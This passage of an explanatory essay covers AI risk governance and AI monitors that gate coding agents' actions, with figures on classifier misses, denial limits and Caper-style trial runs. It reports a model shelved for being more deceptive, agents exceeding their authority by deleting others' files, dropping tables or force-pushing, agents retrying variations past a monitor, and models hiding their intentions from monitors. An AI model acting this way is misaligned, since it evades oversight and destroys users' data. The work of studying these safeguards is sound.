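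A developer that signs must write down in advance how it will decide whether each of these risks is acceptable. It defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may go on developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act first, for instance by adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then reassess the risks. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report that explains its reasons for going ahead, the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and how it made the decision.

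The code divides responsibility among people as well:

- **Oversight:** a supervisory board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages the risks.
- **Ownership:** named executives manage the risks, and can assign parts of the work to managers below them.
- **Support and monitoring:** at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps to manage and monitor the risks, and may not also run the research or products that create them.
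- **Assurance:** internal or outside auditors check that the process works.

AI systems can run the tests and draft the report, but a model could not fill any of these roles. The weak point is that each developer chooses its own tiers. The US military's matrix sets which risks are too large for a program manager to accept alone, while a company under the code largely decides this for itself, subject to questions from the AI Office.

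In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, quoted by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

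NASA kept flying after the damage to its O-rings exceeded the limit its engineers had calculated. OpenAI, by contrast, cancelled a release, at some commercial cost, when the model missed a standard. That is better evidence of a working limit than any written policy, but it is only one case. Outsiders don't know how far short the model fell, who made the final decision, or whether a narrower miss would also have stopped the release. Cancelling a release also doesn't settle whether the company's own staff and agents may use the model. The EU code requires a judgement that the risks are acceptable for that use too.

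## When should an AI monitor stop and ask a person?

A reviewer can stop a pull request before it reaches customers, but a coding agent may run hundreds of commands before there is a pull request to review. If one of those commands deletes the shop's payment records, rejecting the code afterwards won't restore them. Somebody has to judge risky actions before they run, and until recently that was usually the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file.

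People who get too many approval requests stop reading them carefully, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness, but many users also switched the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent had acted on automatic approval, which some users had chosen because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, a long run of approvals may also reflect habit or deadline pressure rather than trust.

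Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by giving most of these decisions to a second AI system, which monitors the agent and involves a person only occasionally.

### A fast filter and a slower check

Anthropic's version is called auto mode. The agent can read files and edit the project's own files without a check, because developers can review and undo those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether each action may run. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

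The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent tried to go further than the user had authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
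|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter followed by reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage checks only the actions that the filter has flagged, so it can clear false alarms but can't catch a dangerous action that the filter missed. It also sometimes clears a dangerous action by mistake. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, it cuts the number blocked from 850 to 40.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how common overreaching is and how much harm it does. If one action in 100 is dangerous, the reasoning check is the better choice as long as a missed danger is less than about 77 times as harmful as a false alarm. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, the figure is about 780. A false alarm usually leads only to a retry, so a team working on its live payment database could reasonably prefer the stricter filter. The 17% is also uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases,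 and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

### Three questions in 10,000 actions

OpenAI's Auto-review works at the edge of a sandbox. Its coding agent, Codex, can act freely inside the sandbox, and a separate reviewing agent judges requests to do something outside it, such as contacting a website. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI:

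| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review denied | 7 |
| Codex continued in a safer way after a denial | 4 |
| Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overreaching actions in artificial test cases. It can't deny actions Codex takes within the sandbox, because it never reviews them.

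### Deny first, ask later

Each check gives a yes-or-no verdict, but both companies have built a graded response around it. If the monitor allows the action, the agent may proceed. If the monitor denies it, the agent can try to find a safer way to do the job. A person has to get involved only if that fails or the denials accumulate.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| After one denial | The agent tries a safer way | The agent tries a safer way, or stops and asks |
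| When the system interrupts | 3 denials in a row, or 20 in the session | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| What happens then | The user gets approval prompts again | Codex abandons its current task and warns the user |

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex also receives the reason for each denial and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. A user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes through Auto-review again, and the reviewer can still refuse it if the company's policy bars users from authorising that kind of action.

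Auto mode now gives its agent less information about why an action was blocked. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* says that in most sessions the reason given is the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", because the classifier scores severity instead of writing an explanation. Without a specific reason, the agent may find it harder to choose a safer alternative, and a person who has to step in learns little from the message.

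The limit on denials stops an agent from trying one variation after another until something gets through. Suppose an agent makes three different attempts at the same dangerous result, and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each. At least one would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that blocks one attempt will tend to block similar ones. False alarms rarely trigger the limit, because at a rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 of them.

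In some sessions, there is nobody to ask, such as when an agent runs overnight from a script. Anthropic originally ended such a session when it reached the limit on denials. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now says that the blocked action doesn't run but the agent carries on with its other work. The session therefore continues after a series of denials that would otherwise have brought in a person.

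Auto mode and Auto-review mostly wait for repeated denials before asking a person, so if the monitor wrongly approves a single irreversible action, no person hears about it beforehand. Under Chow's rule, the monitor would instead ask for help whenever its own chance of error was too high.

### What "clean up" authorises

Suppose a developer tells an agent to "clean up the test payments", and the agent proposes to delete every row in a table. The monitor has to judge whether the deletion could do serious harm and whether the developer agreed to it. It can often judge the harm from the command, but whether the developer agreed depends on what they meant by a vague phrase.

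In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR", the classifier took this to cover a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

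An independent experiment suggests that much of the missing information was never in the conversation. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the monitors in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on operations tasks with deliberately vague requests. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting another user's files, and the monitor approved.

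Of the 143 actions that went beyond what the test allowed, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's earlier results. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request (for example, that the agent could delete only the current user's files) and resubmitted the same actions.

| Monitor | Out-of-scope actions approved with the original request | With the rule stated |
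|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% |

The monitors also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Stronger models didn't reliably help. But the stated rules were complete and came from the test's own answers, whereas a real developer would often forget a rule.

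Some errors remained even when the monitor detected that the user hadn't agreed. Codex's monitor rates authorisation and risk separately. In one run, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, and approved 16 of them, mostly for reasons such as the action being small or reversible. Those reasons concern risk, not authorisation. A developer has no right to delete another user's files just because they are easy to replace.

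This also affects what a monitor should ask. A developer can approve "May I run this command?" without much thought, but answering "Should I delete only your files, or everyone's?" means supplying the fact that the monitor lacks. Asking before the agent starts would be better still, since the agents in the study almost never went out of scope when a request named its target directly.

### One dangerous request in ten, or nine

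In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the decision by comparing the classifier with people. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

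Anthropic's totals are enough to reconstruct how the two sets of verdicts overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so having a tired person also review every request would have added almost nothing. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, perhaps because the missed commands looked less dangerous to both.

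Suppose the shop's agents make 1,000 requests and ten are dangerous. At these rates, a person stops about one of the ten, and the classifier stops about nine. If the classifier's false-alarm rate is 0.4%, it also blocks about four of the 990 harmless requests.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the gap between the testers and the classifier, because even fresh testers missed five commands in six. The testers were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work.

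The 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human judgement, since people did much better in another experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The prompts described each action in plain language, and there were too few of them to cause much fatigue. The actions were also everyday ones, and an unrequested bank search is easier to recognise than a destructive shell command.

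Anthropic's evidence from real use points the same way as its experiment but is weaker. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on what gets flagged. If the safety systems flagged more auto mode sessions for trivial problems, the share with serious harm would fall even if the number of serious cases stayed the same.

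A company that sells a coding agent also benefits if customers let it run longer without interruption. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. But some of its evidence comes from Apollo Research, an outside AI safety organisation that attacked the classifier with artificial cases. The classifier's miss rate on these cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that a classifier is better than constant requests for confirmation, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent tests. A skilled attacker or a model that hides its intentions can deceive monitors of this kind, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge about their own monitor.

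### When the request is vague

Independent tests have found much worse miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous operations tasks. Auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. Some of these were edits to project files, which skip the classifier by design. Among the actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 31.9% of those that were permitted.

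Yang and colleagues used the same 128 tasks with newer versions, so their results aren't evidence from a different kind of work. The monitors approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code.

| Test | Stopped out of ten |
|---|---|
| Testers, planted dangerous commands | 1.4 |
| Auto mode, the same commands | 8.9 |
| Auto mode, 52 real overreaching actions | 8.3 |
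| Auto mode, vague requests (Ji and colleagues, checked actions only) | 3.0 |
| Auto mode, vague requests (Yang and colleagues) | 4.6 |
| Codex, vague requests | 0.7 |
| Qwen Code, vague requests | 2.0 |

These rows measure different abilities. The planted commands looked dangerous to anyone who read them, but many actions in the vague tasks were wrong only because of a rule the monitor hadn't been told. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workload was so different.

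The results are still worrying for vague requests, because the monitors barely distinguished out-of-scope actions from permitted ones. In Yang and colleagues' test, Claude Code's monitor blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of permitted ones, while the other two monitors blocked permitted actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones. The 46% figure is based on only 24 actions, and when the researchers had the monitor judge them on three occasions, it missed 13, 10 and 16.

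### Few enough to read

A developer who spends five seconds on each of 720 prompts spends an hour and learns very little. Three prompts at ten minutes each would take half as long and leave time to open the files. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that users read plans more carefully, though it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because they may reject a plan when they simply want a different design.

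Sending fewer prompts isn't enough by itself to help people catch overreaching actions. In Yan's experiment, one group had an AI model handle the safest actions, which cut the prompts from 18 to ten and left all seven overreaching actions for the person to judge. That group blocked 53.9% of them, no better than the group that saw everything. A third group wrote standing rules in advance but mostly chose "ask me", and blocked only about 40%. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated fatigue and similarly found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. However, its fatigue model was an assumption, and different settings changed which policy did best.

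A good first test is whether anyone can undo the action. If an agent edits a project file badly, version control can restore the old version, so a developer loses little by finding out that afternoon. If it deletes customer records that have no backup, a later review can't prevent the harm, so the monitor has to deny the action or ask a person before it runs. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* similarly says that everyday low-risk actions should run smoothly and higher-risk ones should stop for review.

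In auto mode, teams can write an "ask" rule that always brings up a prompt for a particular command, such as one that publishes code or changes a live database, so they don't have to rely on the classifier to recognise these cases. They should keep the list of rules short, or the prompts will become routine again.

### How good does the person have to be?

Asking someone who approves nearly everything mainly adds a delay. Suppose, as in the payment example, that approving a dangerous action costs 10, needlessly refusing a harmless one costs 1 and asking a person costs 0.5. If the action can't be undone, the only alternatives to asking are to allow it or refuse it. The case for asking is again strongest at a 1 in 11 chance of danger, where allowing and refusing both have an expected loss of 0.91. The expected loss from asking at that point is

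0.5 + (10/11) × the share of dangerous requests that the person approves

if the person never refuses a harmless request. This is below 0.91 only when the person catches more than 55% of the dangerous ones. The testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6%, so at these costs, asking them would never have been the best choice.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found that better information can raise that share. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, and gave different groups different amounts of information. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor. The request itself doesn't reveal the problem, because the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

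| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from having the evidence. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory.

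Still, the improvement is large enough to change whether the monitor should ask. Counting both kinds of mistake, the expected loss from asking is 1.08 with the short description, which is worse than refusing the action, and 0.85 with the consequence stated, which is slightly better. The people, the value of their time and the requests would all be different at the shop, but there too, asking may be worthwhile only if the monitor includes the evidence.

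### Running the command before deciding

The text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. A developer might ask an agent to update a shop's database with `make migrate`, which runs whatever instructions the project keeps under that name. Depending on the project, those instructions could add a column or delete three tables.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that finds out by trying. It works in four steps:

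1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, which is isolated and has no network connection.
2. It runs the proposed command there and records what changes, which secrets the command reads and whether it tries to connect to anything.
3. It condenses the record into a short report, and an AI approver compares the report with the user's request.
4. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and tells the agent what was wrong.

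The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems, including auto mode, on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, had 682 tasks and contained legitimate requests that could lead to harm if an agent handled them carelessly. The second had 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, each paired with a harmless version that had an identical request and command.

| | Harm in SABER tasks | Harm in hidden-damage tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
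|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

This test ran auto mode's classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna instead of the Claude model that Anthropic uses, so the classifier's figures may not match the real product's. But no model could have told the twins apart by looking only at the command and request, because those were identical. When the researchers had an AI approver predict a command's effects instead of observing them, harm in the hidden-damage tasks fell to 3.9%, but the approver also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

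In one case the user had asked for `make migrate`. Auto mode allowed it, and the command dropped three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes with no backup, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the safe part of the migration.

Caper's approver is an AI, but a report like this would also help a person. "This command deleted three tables in a trial run, and there is no backup" gives a developer much more information than "Allow `make migrate`?" *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

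Caper can undo only what happens inside the isolated environment, so the shop couldn't try out a real refund or an email to customers and then take it back. For such actions, the prompt has to describe the likely effects and list what nobody has checked. Hossain and colleagues designed their monitor to report missing evidence as "unknown", separately from a violation, so that a gap in the records isn't mistaken for an all-clear.

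### Asking the right person

Both auto mode and Auto-review send their questions to the person running the agent. That person usually knows what they meant by "clean up", so they are the right person to ask about the scope of the task. But even if they approve the action, they may not have the authority to accept the risk of losing the shop's payment records.

A company can handle some of this in advance, just as it can delegate the acceptance of routine risks. A specific request from the user can override Anthropic's "soft" rules but not its "hard" ones. For example, "force-push this branch" is specific enough to override a soft rule, but "clean up the repo" isn't. By default, the hard rules cover sending the company's data to outsiders. OpenAI's override is similar in that the reviewer can refuse even after the user has approved.

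In auto mode, a developer's own exception can cancel a soft rule set by the company, so a company that wants a firm boundary has to use a hard rule or block the action before it reaches the classifier. The shop could reasonably block agents from deleting customer records at all, and have the developer take any request for an exception to the head of payments. An answer may take a day, but agents can't delete the records while the developer waits.

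### Logging a concern and carrying on

A monitor could also record a concern and let the agent continue, which has the advantage of not interrupting anyone. Auto mode does something similar when an agent hands part of its work to a helper, or subagent. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did. If the classifier finds a problem, it attaches a warning to the results and passes them back to the first agent.

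There are good reasons for this. The classifier has already checked the subagent's individual actions, discarding the results wouldn't undo them, and the first agent can take the warning into account. But the work continues with a known problem that no person has accepted, so the warning is a deferred finding with no owner or expiry date, and only another AI system is certain to read it.

Entries in such a log can pile up just as postponed fixes do. If the shop's agents take 100,000 actions a week and the monitor logs a concern about one in 1,000, somebody has to check 100 entries a week, and a serious entry looks much like the rest.

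Logging therefore suits actions that someone can still reverse when they read the entry. An odd edit on a development branch can wait until the pull request, as long as the reviewer sees the monitor's note and can't merge without dealing with it. But the shop would read a note about a deleted customer table only after it had lost the data.
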